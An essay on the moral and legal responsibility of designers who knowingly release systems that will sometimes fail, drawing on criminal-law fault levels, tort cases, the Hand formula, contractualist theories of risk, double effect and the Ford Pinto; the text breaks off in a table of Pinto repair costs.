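# The moral responsibility of designers who build systems they know will fail

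## Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The responsibility of designers for failures they foresee is a question for moral philosophy, law and engineering ethics. It arises when someone builds a thing that many people will use, knowing that it will sometimes fail. Engineers estimate how often a brake, a valve or a program will fail, decide how much failure they can accept, and release the product, and some of the failures injure people.

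A designer who knows her system will fail doesn't cause harm on purpose, or quite by accident. She would have been glad if every unit had worked, but she expected harm, perhaps had a figure for it, and went ahead. Criminal lawyers have the most finely graded vocabulary for cases between purpose and accident. Few designers ever face a criminal charge, but the terms are useful outside the courtroom because they distinguish what people wanted, what they foresaw and what they should have foreseen.

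### Four levels of fault

In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code for US states to adopt in whole or in part. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability, meaning how much blame a person deserves for an act. Section 2.02, included in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a selection of the Code's provisions, defines four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. New Hampshire's version, the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, is a statute that uses the same four terms.

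A single design can illustrate intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. An engineer designs a household water heater in which a spring opens a switch to cut the power once the water is hot enough. In the second winter, the spring in one heater wears through, the switch stays closed, the water comes close to boiling, and a child who turns on the tap suffers serious burns. The four cases share these facts and differ only in what was in the engineer's mind when she signed the drawings.

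Suppose she hates her employer and chose a weak spring so that burned customers would ruin the company. She acted purposely, because causing burns was her "conscious object". People aim at their means as well as their ends, so this is true even though she wanted the burns only as a way to ruin the company. The definition doesn't require harm to be likely, so she would have acted purposely even if she had thought the spring would probably hold.

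If she has no grudge and signs because the launch date is close, she still acts knowingly under the Code. She has watched spring after spring wear through on the test bench, so she is aware that it is "practically certain" that her conduct will cause the burns, even though she would be relieved if they never came.

In a milder version, she has read a supplier's note warning that the spring may wear early. She thinks a failure is quite possible but far from certain, and she signs without ordering a test. She is reckless if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and if disregarding it was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in her place.

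Suppose instead that she never thought about wear, although any competent engineer would have asked how long the spring lasts. Then she was negligent, because she should have been aware of the risk and was not. The Code again requires a gross deviation, this time from the care a reasonable person would take, so criminal negligence is much worse than the ordinary carelessness for which civil courts award damages.

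Strict liability ranks below all of these because it holds someone liable for a harm without any showing of fault. Under it, the company must compensate the family even if no test could have revealed the flaw in the spring. The Code permits conviction without fault only for minor offences that it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant not to require fault.

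Proof of a higher level of fault satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor can establish recklessness by proving knowledge or purpose. If a statute names no level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Criminal fault under the Code therefore ordinarily requires at least awareness of a risk.

Under a further rule, the engineer knows a fact, such as that the spring is defective, if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it is false. She knows a result, such as that the spring will burn someone, only if she is practically certain of it. A designer can therefore know about a defect but be only reckless about the injury it causes.

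### Foresight and awareness in English law

English judges have drawn some of these lines differently. The leading case on intention is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the boy died. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to cause serious injury. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to do really serious harm, so the court had to decide whether foreseeing such harm could count as intending it, even without desiring it.

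The courts had struggled with that point for decades. In an earlier case, *Hyam*, a woman had burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. The three judges who upheld her murder conviction gave three different accounts of how likely the harm had to seem to her. In *Woollin* the trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It approved, with one verb changed, the direction that Lord Lane had set out in *Regina v Nedrick*, a 1986 appeal by a man who had poured paraffin through a front door and set it alight, killing a child. Under that direction, a jury may find intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty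 (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant realised this.

It is a little unclear how far the rule goes. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, said its effect was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which makes such foresight a kind of intention. But the direction only permits the jury to find intention, and Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 chapter summary*, a guide for law students, says the jury may "choose to find intention". On either reading, English law can treat a state of mind as intention when the American Code would class it as knowledge, as with the engineer who watched the springs wear through.

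Lord Steyn was dealing with murder, and he warned that "intent" need not have precisely the same meaning throughout the criminal law. Virtual certainty is also a hard test to meet. He conceded that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team might not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, in which case the verdict would be manslaughter. A designer who puts the chance of a fatal failure at one in three is far from foreseeing death as virtually certain.

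The leading case on recklessness is *R v G*, which the House of Lords decided in 2003. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, two boys set fire to newspapers in a yard behind a shop and left, expecting the papers to burn out on the concrete floor. The fire spread to a bin and then to the shop, causing £1 million of damage. Neither boy had realised this might happen. Under an older precedent, *Caldwell*, their ignorance was no defence if the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person. The judges overruled *Caldwell*, and a person is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

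The Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage*, a guide for prosecutors, applies this definition to damage to property. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which advises judges on directing juries, considers it likely to govern every statutory offence of recklessness unless Parliament has provided otherwise. The Judicial College adds that judges need not qualify the word "risk", so even a small risk can count if it was unreasonable to take it. The American definition requires a substantial risk. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, South Australia's offences of recklessly causing harm do too.

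Under the English rule, a person who notices a risk and then puts it out of his mind still counts as having noticed it, and a court may treat wilful blindness, a deliberate refusal to inquire, as knowledge. But an engineer who never thought that a part might wear out is not reckless, however obvious the danger was to everyone else.

### Wrong, blame and payment

The levels of fault rank how much someone is to blame. Whether the act was wrong and who should pay for the damage are separate questions.

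Albuquerque (2024), in *Recklessness and Responsibility*, separates wrong from blame using the case of Jack, a pharmacist. A set of capsules has been filled with the wrong medicine and put in the matching container. Jack fills a prescription from it, and his customer Michelle suffers a minor seizure. He plainly wronged her by giving her those capsules, but it is far from obvious that he is morally responsible for the wrong. He was not coerced or acting under a compulsion, so if he has an excuse, it is that he didn't know about the error. Either way, a legal system could make the pharmacy compensate Michelle without blaming Jack or anyone else, on the ground that the pharmacy profits from the sales and can insure against errors.

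A designer can also deserve blame without owing anyone compensation. The engineer who chose a weak spring to ruin her employer deserves severe blame even if every spring holds and there is no injured customer to compensate. After a real accident, people tend to confuse the questions of who is to blame, who must pay and whether the product should have been sold. They treat a settlement as a confession, or an engineer's evident good faith as proof that the company was right to sell the product. Neither inference is sound, because the law may require a firm to pay regardless of fault, and a conscientious engineer may have approved something that nobody should have sold.

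### What "knowing it will fail" can mean

The level of fault depends heavily on what the designer knew, and "she knew it would fail" can mean at least four things.

The weakest kind of knowledge a designer can have about failure is that something will go wrong. Everyone who has worked on a large system knows this. A designer who knows only this can't identify the faulty part, the cause or the victim, and so can do little beyond taking general precautions, such as adding spare capacity, scheduling inspections and providing a way to shut the system down. If this knowledge were enough for blame, engineers would be to blame for every accident in the systems they work on.

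Knowledge of a failure rate is more definite. Suppose the company fits a better spring than the ones that failed on the bench, and tests show that it will stick in one heater in 20,000 each year. Assume for simplicity that each failure burns one person and that failures are independent. With 400,000 heaters in use, the engineer should expect about twenty burns a year. The chance of a year with none is (1 − 1/20,000)^400,000, or roughly two in a billion. It is therefore almost certain that some customer will be burned, even though the risk to any one household is small.

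This is statistical knowledge, which is hard to place on the scale of culpability. With each heater, the engineer imposes a 1 in 20,000 risk of injury, which may or may not be reckless. But when she decides to sell 400,000 of them, she is practically certain that someone will be injured, and this meets the Code's definition of knowledge. The heater is the same under both descriptions, and how much moral weight this sort of knowledge carries is disputed.

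A designer may instead know of a particular defect and how it leads to failure. For example, the springs from one supplier may have a hairline crack that heat will open. The expected number of burns might be no higher than before, but the engineer now knows of a specific fault to repair. A residual failure rate may be the best that anyone can achieve at the price, but shipping springs with a visible crack needs a separate justification.

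Last, she may have individualized knowledge, meaning she knows that the product will hurt a particular person. The engineer learns that a cracked spring went into the heater at one address, where a carer bathes a disabled man every morning. She can phone to warn them, and hardly anyone would accept a calculation of costs as an excuse for not calling. Designers are seldom in this position, though, because the product has usually passed to others by the time anyone can identify a victim.

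A designer can move through several of these categories during the life of one product. Suppose she releases a heater knowing its failure rate, and after complaints arrive, an investigator finds a crack in a failed switch. Continuing to sell the heater is then a new decision, made with better knowledge than the decision to launch it. Any judgement of her has to establish the facts and the date of the decision being judged.

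### When a foreseen risk is justified

Recklessness in both American and English law requires awareness of a risk and the lack of a justification for taking it. In cases against engineers, the argument is mostly about justification, rather than about awareness as it is when boys set fire to newspapers. An engineer who does her job properly looks for ways the product can fail and writes them down, so her awareness is seldom in doubt.

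A designer who knows of a risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustified. Otherwise, a designer who tested her system and found a danger would be more culpable than a colleague who never ran a test, and prudent designers would learn as little as possible. People may knowingly run a risk when the benefit is worth the danger and no reasonable precaution would remove it. For example, surgeons foresee that some of their patients will die on the operating table, and any heater that makes water hot enough to be useful can scald.

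In England, the jury, not the defendant, decides whether a risk was justified, based on the circumstances as the defendant knew them. Albuquerque defends a similar view of moral blame, in which the risk must be unjustified and the agent must be aware of it, but the agent need not believe it is unjustified. An engineer who sincerely thought a two-week delay worse than a one-in-ten chance of burning a child cannot use that belief as a defence. But because the court considers the circumstances as she knew them, it cannot hold against her what only the accident revealed.

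The best-known attempt to put justification into figures comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying a cargo of flour, lay at a Manhattan pier. While her attendant was ashore, a tug's crew tried to move some of the moored barges, and she broke loose, drifted off and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court's ruling on, among other things, whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. In the algebraic form that Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* sets out, the owner is liable for omitting the precaution if

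B < P × L.

In the heater example, a spring that sticks in one heater in 20,000 each year will stick in about one in 2,000 over a ten-year life. If a burn causes a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $25 per heater. A tougher spring would cost $3 more and cut the lifetime chance of failure to 1 in 40,000, reducing the expected loss to $1.25. Spending $3 would prevent $23.75 in expected losses, so by this test the company would be negligent not to use the tougher spring. A second, independent switch would remove the remaining risk but cost $15, far more than $1.25, so the company may leave it out.

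Across 400,000 heaters, the tougher spring reduces the expected number of burns from 200 to ten. The designer can foresee those ten burns and could buy a switch that would prevent them, but under Hand's test she has no duty to install it.

The test measures care without regard to anyone's state of mind, so the result is the same whether the engineer did the calculation and ignored it or never thought of doing it. This makes it better suited to deciding who was careless, and hence who pays, than to deciding how much blame anyone deserves. It also has no margin, so a company that declines a $24 precaution against a $25 expected loss fails the test, though no one would call a one-dollar difference the gross deviation that the Model Penal Code requires for a crime.

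A more serious problem for a moral judgement is that P × L adds up losses regardless of who bears them. The company keeps the $15, or customers as a group do if competition forces the price down, but ten people suffer the burns. Hand's formula counts all their burns alike. Some of the ten may have read a warning label and preferred the cheaper model, but others will be tenants or their children, who saved nothing when the landlord chose the heater and had no chance to refuse it.

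## The tunnel builders: knowing that someone will be hurt

The water heater maker who leaves out the second switch expects ten customers to be burned but can't say which ones. Criminal lawyers have long used a similar example. Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, pointed out that a contractor who sets out to build a large tunnel can be all but certain that some workers will die, yet nobody calls the contractor a murderer. Kenneth Simons, who writes on fault in crime and tort (the law of civil claims for injury), varied the example in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) to find out how much the contractor's near certainty matters.

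In his version, Agatha builds the tunnel with every precaution a reasonable builder would take and still expects deaths. Bertha skips some of those precautions. Eleanor can save the project only by crushing one trapped worker who is in her way, and she does.

Suppose Agatha employs 2,000 people, each with an independent 1 in 400 risk of dying on the job. She should expect five deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is about 0.7 percent. If Bertha's cost-cutting raises each worker's risk to 1 in 250, she should expect eight. Eleanor's decision kills one man, fewer than Agatha should expect to die when she decides to start digging, yet almost everyone would judge Eleanor's decision far worse.

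### Why courts would treat Eleanor differently

Under the Model Penal Code, a person who kills knowingly commits murder. Eleanor is practically certain that the man will die, so she is guilty of murder, however much she regrets it. But Agatha is also practically certain that people will die, and the Code's definition of knowledge doesn't obviously exclude her.

If it did cover her, being careful would hardly help her, because knowledge, unlike recklessness, doesn't require the risk to be unjustified. She would need a separate defence.

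Tort lawyers have addressed the same difficulty. CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an online casebook for law students, reproduces the definition of intent from section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, one of the American Law Institute's summaries of American law, which judges often follow. A person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". Read literally, this definition implies that Agatha intends her workers' deaths.

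The drafters addressed this in comment e to the section. They gave the examples of a landowner who commissions a high-rise and can confidently predict that some builders will be seriously injured, a railway company that can be sure its trains will hurt people over the years, and a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will cut themselves. According to the comment, none of them causes those injuries intentionally. The drafters advised courts to apply the substantial-certainty test only where the defendant knows that her conduct will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of people within a limited area. The test becomes less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the period gets longer and the chain of causes gets more complicated.

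The line matters in practice because an American employee hurt at work usually receives workers' compensation and loses the right to sue unless the injury was intentional. CALI prints a 1993 Louisiana appeal, *Villa v. Derouen*, that depended on this exception. Michael Derouen pointed a cutting torch at a colleague, Eusebio Villa, crouched over a weld with his hood down, and released gas that ignited and burned Villa's groin. Derouen testified that he had only wanted to get Villa's attention. The court held that he must either have intended the gas to touch Villa or have been substantially certain that it would, which was enough for battery even though he intended no burn. It ordered Derouen and his insurer to pay $174,307. If a forecast of injuries counted as intent, anyone hurt in Agatha's tunnel could argue that the injury was intentional too. On any site large enough for accidents to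 be predictable, the ordinary accidents that workers' compensation exists to cover would become intentional torts.

Comment e explains less well a 2016 ruling by a federal court in Alabama, because the class of victims was not small. According to the complaint, 3M and a subsidiary were discharging two persistent industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, into the Tennessee River thirteen miles upstream of where a local authority drew its drinking water. Customers of six water suppliers sued for battery, arguing that the companies had in effect touched them with the chemicals. The judge refused to dismiss the claim because the companies allegedly knew that the chemicals remained in the treated water, and so could be substantially certain that people would use it. The ruling decided only that the claim could go forward, and it left open whether people who drank the water had consented.

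The size of the class matters less here than what was certain to happen to each member. Battery requires contact but not injury. Everyone who drank the water was nearly certain to come into contact with the chemicals, whereas each of Agatha's workers will probably finish the tunnel unhurt. A court can therefore find intent toward thousands of people at once without having to find that the knife manufacturer also had intent, since its typical customer will never be hurt by the knife.

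### What repetition changes

Simons's explanation begins with the principle that an agent does not become more culpable merely by repeating an act, or by exposing more people to the same risk, even if harm to someone becomes nearly certain as a result.

A hypothetical company makes ski lifts whose safety bar springs open once in ten million rides, and each time someone falls to their death. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one death in n rides is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the risk per ride.

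| Rides | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one small resort, one season) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 50 million (all the company's lifts, one season) | 5 | 99.3% |

The owner of the small resort can reasonably expect a season without a death, but the manufacturer can't. Yet a skier on the lift runs the same risk for the same benefit, and could demand the same precautions, whether we count only that resort's lift or every lift the manufacturer has sold. If the bar is safe enough for her, it is hard to see how strangers riding the same model on another mountain could make it unsafe for her.

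If near certainty of a death raised the manufacturer's fault from recklessness to knowledge, the manufacturer could reduce its fault by splitting into 500 firms. Each would supply one small resort and have at most a 1 percent chance of killing anyone in a season, so none would know that its lifts would kill someone. The same skiers would still ride the same lifts, and the same number would die. A difference in culpability that a company can create or remove by reorganising is a poor measure of how much blame anyone deserves.

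The principle says that repetition *alone* makes no difference, but scale often changes other things too. Most importantly for designers, they pay for a redesign once, however many people use the product. Suppose a better bar would cost $30 million to develop and almost nothing to fit, and would prevent all of these deaths. Over twenty seasons the small resort should expect 0.2 deaths, so if it had to pay for the redesign by itself, it would spend $150 million per life saved. The manufacturer should expect a hundred deaths over the same period, so it would spend $300,000 per life saved. Declining the redesign is therefore defensible for the resort but not for the manufacturer, even though the risk per ride is the same. The manufacturer's conduct is worse because the precaution is cheap relative to the lives it would save, and that would be just as true if a death in any one season were only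 likely.

The cost might instead rise with use. If the only remedy were an extra attendant costing $20 a ride, preventing one death would cost $200 million both at the small resort and across the whole company.

Bertha's fault is easier to identify on this view. She exposes each worker to a 1 in 250 risk when she could reasonably have offered 1 in 400, and if she knows this, she is reckless toward all of them, including the great majority who survive. She would be just as reckless on a site with ten workers, where she would probably kill nobody. Employing 2,000 means that she wrongs more people and is likely to owe more compensation, but it doesn't mean that she kills knowingly. Agatha's risk to each worker was justified, so she isn't at fault for employing 2,000 of them.

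### Risk concentrated on one person

Repetition explains why Agatha is innocent. Simons explains why Eleanor is not by adding that a highly concentrated risk, one that falls on a single person with near certainty, is especially hard to justify.

Agatha can give each worker a reason to accept the job. The chance of death is 1 in 400, she has reduced it as far as she reasonably could, and in return the worker earns wages and the public gets a tunnel. A worker might refuse, but a sensible person could accept. Eleanor can't give the trapped man a comparable reason, because he is almost certain to die and no wage would make that a fair bargain.

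Lawyers usually describe the difference between the two builders as one between statistical and individualized knowledge. The word "individualized" is useful only if it refers to how the risk is distributed, because the difference doesn't quite depend on knowing who the victim is. Agatha may know all 2,000 of her workers by name, and Eleanor may know only that someone is shouting behind the rock. But Eleanor knows that her next act will almost certainly kill whoever is there.

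Risk can be more or less concentrated. If Eleanor's trapped man had an even chance of escaping, she would no longer be practically certain of killing him, but she would still expose him to two hundred times the risk that Agatha imposes on any one person. The legal categories divide at near certainty, but well before that point, a growing risk becomes steadily harder to justify morally to the person who bears it.

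Simons allows exceptions to the principle about repetition, one of which is defiance. An inspector fines a contractor for leaving a shaft unfenced, and the contractor leaves it unfenced the next month and again the month after. No month is more dangerous than the first, but each repetition is better evidence of contempt for the rule or for the people it protects, and we blame people for contempt. Selling another thousand heaters from an approved design doesn't show such contempt, but it may if the burns unit has already telephoned.

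The other exception concerns risks with almost no justification. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night for amusement may have only a small chance of hitting any given car, but nothing justifies the danger, and if he continues for hours he can be nearly sure of hurting somebody. Few people would distinguish him from a person who kills knowingly. American criminal law already has a category for him, because the Model Penal Code treats a reckless killing as murder when the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. A firm that let customers die only to save a few cents per unit could be treated the same way. A written forecast of deaths would not by itself put a firm in that class, though there was a famous dispute over the Ford Pinto about whether a cost-benefit study is evidence of guilt.

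### Are there any statistical people?

Lisa Heinzerling, an American environmental lawyer, rejects the contrast between known and statistical victims. In *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000) she criticised the way regulators put a price on "statistical lives", as though the people whom pollution kills were a separate kind of being with weaker claims. In her view, there are no statistical people. Everyone who dies in Agatha's tunnel will be a particular person with a name and a family, just like the man behind Eleanor's rock. Agatha's inability to name them in advance is a limit on her knowledge and doesn't weaken their claims.

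This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that anonymous deaths matter less. It doesn't refute Simons, whose argument can give every death the same weight. Each of Agatha's five victims loses as much as Eleanor's one, and their families have as much to grieve. The difference is that, at the time of her decision, Agatha exposed each man to a 1 in 400 chance of death, a risk she could defend to him, while Eleanor exposed someone to near-certain death.

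Heinzerling's point has more force when the victim is already determined and the designer just doesn't know who it is. If a pharmacist learns that one of the thousand bottles on his shelves contains poison and keeps selling them, he can truthfully tell each customer that, for all he knows, the risk is 1 in 1,000. But whoever picks up the poisoned bottle is in as much danger as Eleanor's worker. In the heater example of the previous section, if the springs are weak and might wear through in any house, who gets hurt is still at least partly a matter of chance. If a batch of springs is already cracked, the houses in danger are already determined, and the manufacturer could find them by checking serial numbers. A designer who could easily identify the people in danger, but prefers to think about the average risk, deserves little credit for not knowing who they are.

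In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell attack the distinction from the opposite side. They argue that we should judge legal rules only by their effects on people's well-being. On this view, a death is an equal loss whether a builder spreads the risk over thousands or places it on one person, and giving fairness any independent weight can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that halting the work to free a trapped worker would use up the money for a ventilation system that would reduce Agatha's expected deaths from five to one. Before work starts, each of the 2,000 workers faces a 5 in 2,000 risk of death if the company always halts for the trapped man, and a 2 in 2,000 risk if it buys the ventilation and abandons the one worker it expects to be trapped. Every worker thinking only of survival should therefore prefer the rule under which someone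 like Eleanor carries on.

This serious argument shows that concern for the identified victim can lead to more deaths. But it doesn't justify what Eleanor did, because she was saving a construction project, not paying for ventilation. Welfare economists also don't have to treat her and Agatha alike in court. Someone who is nearly certain of killing a particular person seldom has a good enough reason, and can usually avoid it by waiting, so a severe penalty will prevent many bad decisions and few good ones. Severe penalties for every builder who could foresee accidents would stop people from building tunnels. A welfare economist can therefore keep much of the existing law as a rule of thumb. But she can't accept the trapped man's complaint that a fall in everyone's average risk gives *him* no reason to accept being crushed. They disagree about whether a policy has to be justifiable to each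 person it affects, and the philosophers who think it does disagree about when it has to be justifiable to them.

### Judging before or after the loser is known

T. M. Scanlon set out contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As Endörfer (2025) puts it in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Each person may object only on her own behalf. We compare the strongest single objection on each side and never add small objections together, so we may not kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

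In Scanlon's own example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room falls on Jones's arm and begins to give him very painful shocks. Freeing him would require shutting off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon concludes that the station must free Jones immediately. No viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's suffering, and Scanlon does not allow the viewers' disappointments to be added together.

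Broadcasters also build masts and send technicians up them in bad weather, and over the years some technician will probably suffer at least as badly as Jones. It is puzzling that entertainment can justify the masts if it can't justify an hour of Jones's pain. Scanlon answered that we may go ahead if we take reasonable precautions, because a principle that demanded more would be too confining. That answer suits Agatha, but it isn't clear that Scanlon was entitled to it, because the injured technician's loss is still much greater than any viewer's.

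Contractualists have responded in two main ways, which Endörfer explains with a case about aircraft. Parts occasionally fall from aeroplanes and injure people below who never fly. On an *ex ante* view, we consider objections as they stand before anyone is hurt, so each person under the flight path can object only to a tiny risk of injury, and the travellers' interest in flying outweighs it. On an *ex post* view, we give the expected injury its full weight, even though we don't yet know who will suffer it. No traveller would lose as much from a ban on flying, so on this view we ought to ban it. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford objected that avoiding every remote risk to people who don't benefit would be extremely burdensome, and that most daily activities, including driving to work, would be open to the same complaint.

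Johann Frick gives the most developed defence of the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Someone who cared only about one of these children might well choose the riskier vaccine for her. Frick argues that we may then choose it for all of them, although we should expect a thousand deaths, because giving it to a million children amounts to a million separate gambles, each of which we can justify to the child who takes it. His argument provides a foundation for Simons's principle about repetition, which is very close to it. On this view, it is no objection that someone will almost certainly die if each person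 exposed had a good enough reason to accept her own risk.

The ex post view applies only when harm is foreseeable, and that boundary is hard to draw. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, and treats this as equivalent to a probability near one that at least one of them will suffer it, but the two are not equivalent. When ten million skiers each take one ride with a risk of 1 in ten million, the chance of a death is only 63 percent, as in the table above. In the flight-path case, each of ten million people runs a lifetime risk of one in a million, so ten injuries are expected and at least one is nearly certain, which makes the harm foreseeable under either definition. Many projects fall between these two cases, and for them the verdict would depend on how many people happened to be exposed, which should not matter under Simons's principle.

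The ex ante view has its own problem with Eleanor's case. Suppose she had posted a notice on the first day saying that the company would never stop work for a trapped worker and would spend the savings on ventilation. Every worker's chances would improve, so none could object beforehand, and when the rock fell she could point to the notice. Most people would still say that she may not crush the trapped worker. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts such objectionable rules among the faults of the ex ante view, along with the importance it gives to irrelevant information about who people are. Frick replies that we must be able to justify each step of a policy to the people it affects at the time. A vaccination programme passes this test because no step requires a doctor to harm a child she already knows will lose out. Eleanor's rule fails it when someone has to order work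 to continue while a worker is trapped.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If contractualists allow objections based on actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, but if they rely wholly on expected outcomes, their theory may recommend much the same as a cost-benefit analysis. Two proposals try to avoid this. Suikkanen would compare both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live under, so that a family beneath the flight path has a complaint even if nothing ever hits the house. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint by the objective risk a person faces, not by what anyone knows about it. That would distinguish the pharmacist's poisoned bottle from a true lottery, and it would let someone whose heater already has a cracked spring complain of a much larger risk than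 her neighbours, whatever the manufacturer's average. This gives designers a reason to find out whether a failure rate reflects chance or whether particular people are already set to be harmed.

A designer who was right to build a system may still owe something to the people it hurts. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris while tilling his field. Rahul Kumar, who defends air travel on ex ante grounds, attaches two conditions: airlines must take due care, and anyone hurt by debris must have a claim to compensation. Endörfer doubts that the ex ante view can support the second condition. If Jeb could object beforehand only to a one-in-a-million risk, he seems entitled only to compensation for that risk, which for a million-dollar injury is one dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. It also applies to the tenants' children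 who bathe in water from a cheap heater they didn't choose. Even if the manufacturer was right to sell the heater, it would be callous to compensate a burned child only for the risk she faced.

### Double effect and the designer who gains nothing

The doctrine of double effect, an older idea that grew out of Catholic moral theology, distinguishes people who foresee harm from people who aim at it. In its usual form, it permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if four conditions are met. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad.

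American tort law largely ignores the difference between aims and side effects. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, recognise two states of mind as intent, desiring a consequence and acting in the belief that it is certain to follow. They use double effect to explain why the law needs the second. A person may deeply regret one consequence of her act and still go ahead because she wants another. In their view, tort law should treat her as intending both, because given her choices, she preferred causing the harm to not acting. This describes Eleanor well, and it would also describe Agatha if courts treated her forecast as certainty about the consequences of a single act.

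Double effect doesn't clearly separate the two builders either. Agatha's workers die as a side effect, since the tunnel would go just as well if they all lived. Eleanor can try to say the same, since she needs the machinery to move forward and would be delighted if the man rolled clear. Philippa Foot considered a similar excuse in a 1967 paper on abortion and double effect. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it absurd for them to claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death. If crushing the worker is equally close to killing him, Eleanor intends his death as a means. If it isn't, she still fails the last condition, because a construction project is not important enough to justify his death.

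Her case would be harder if lives depended on the project. Lyons notes that the Model Penal Code can justify killing an innocent person when doing so saves more lives than it takes, which conflicts with the traditional absolute prohibition. According to the Code's commentary, many of its examples would also be acceptable under double effect.

Most designers clearly don't use the harm as a means. The heater company profits from using a cheaper part, and the burns contribute nothing to that profit. It would sell as many heaters, and pay fewer claims, if none of the springs happened to stick. A company that designed its springs to break so that customers would buy replacements would need the failures, but it still wouldn't need anyone to be burned.

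But a designer who gains nothing from the failures has satisfied only part of the doctrine, and Foot's paper contains a warning against relying too much on that part. She compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who distribute the same oil to create work. The gravediggers need people to die and the merchants don't, yet both groups would be considered murderers, morally and legally. A supporter of double effect can agree, because the merchants had no reason good enough to justify selling the oil. An engineer who truthfully says she never wanted anyone hurt differs from the gravediggers, but we would still have to ask what the customers got in return for the risk and how cheaply she could have reduced it.

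## The Ford Pinto: putting a price on expected deaths

Ford sold the Pinto, a small, cheap car, from 1970 to 1980. The car became known for fuel-tank fires in rear-end collisions, and crash tests and cheap repairs for the problem did exist. Ford's analysts also put a price on expected deaths, but they did so after the company had designed the car, and their calculation concerned a different kind of accident. Most retellings combine these facts into a story in which Ford knew about the fire risk, worked out that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair, and left the tank alone. The difference matters because people often cite the Pinto as proof that a company that prices deaths has a guilty mind.

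### The tank, the tests and the repairs

Much of the evidence emerged in a lawsuit over a 1972 fire. Tamura (1981) set it out for the California Court of Appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. An appeal court reviewing a verdict resolves conflicts in the evidence in favour of the side that won, so his account gives the case against Ford at its strongest.

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford was in a hurry, and the stylists settled the car's shape before the engineers had done their usual studies. European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put the fuel tank above the rear axle, but the Pinto's shape put it behind the axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space, less than in any other American car. The bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and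 the rear lacked the reinforcement that Ford fitted to its overseas models. In front of the tank, the housing of the differential (the gears between the rear wheels) had a flange and a row of exposed bolt heads.

Ford crash-tested several Pinto prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet a proposed federal rule. The rule would have required cars built in 1972 to hit a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without spilling much fuel, and later cars to do so at 30. The Pinto failed. When a moving barrier struck prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour, the fuel tank slid forward and was punctured. In a production car that hit a fixed barrier at the same speed, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head pierced the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment through split seams.

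Modified cars did better. A rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at 21 miles per hour, and cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles per hour. The trial evidence included prices for many such changes.

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Smooth axle housing | $2.10 |
| Shield between housing and tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| "Flak suit" to cushion the tank | $4.00 |
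| Side and cross members | $4.20 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank above the axle, with a barrier | $9.95 |

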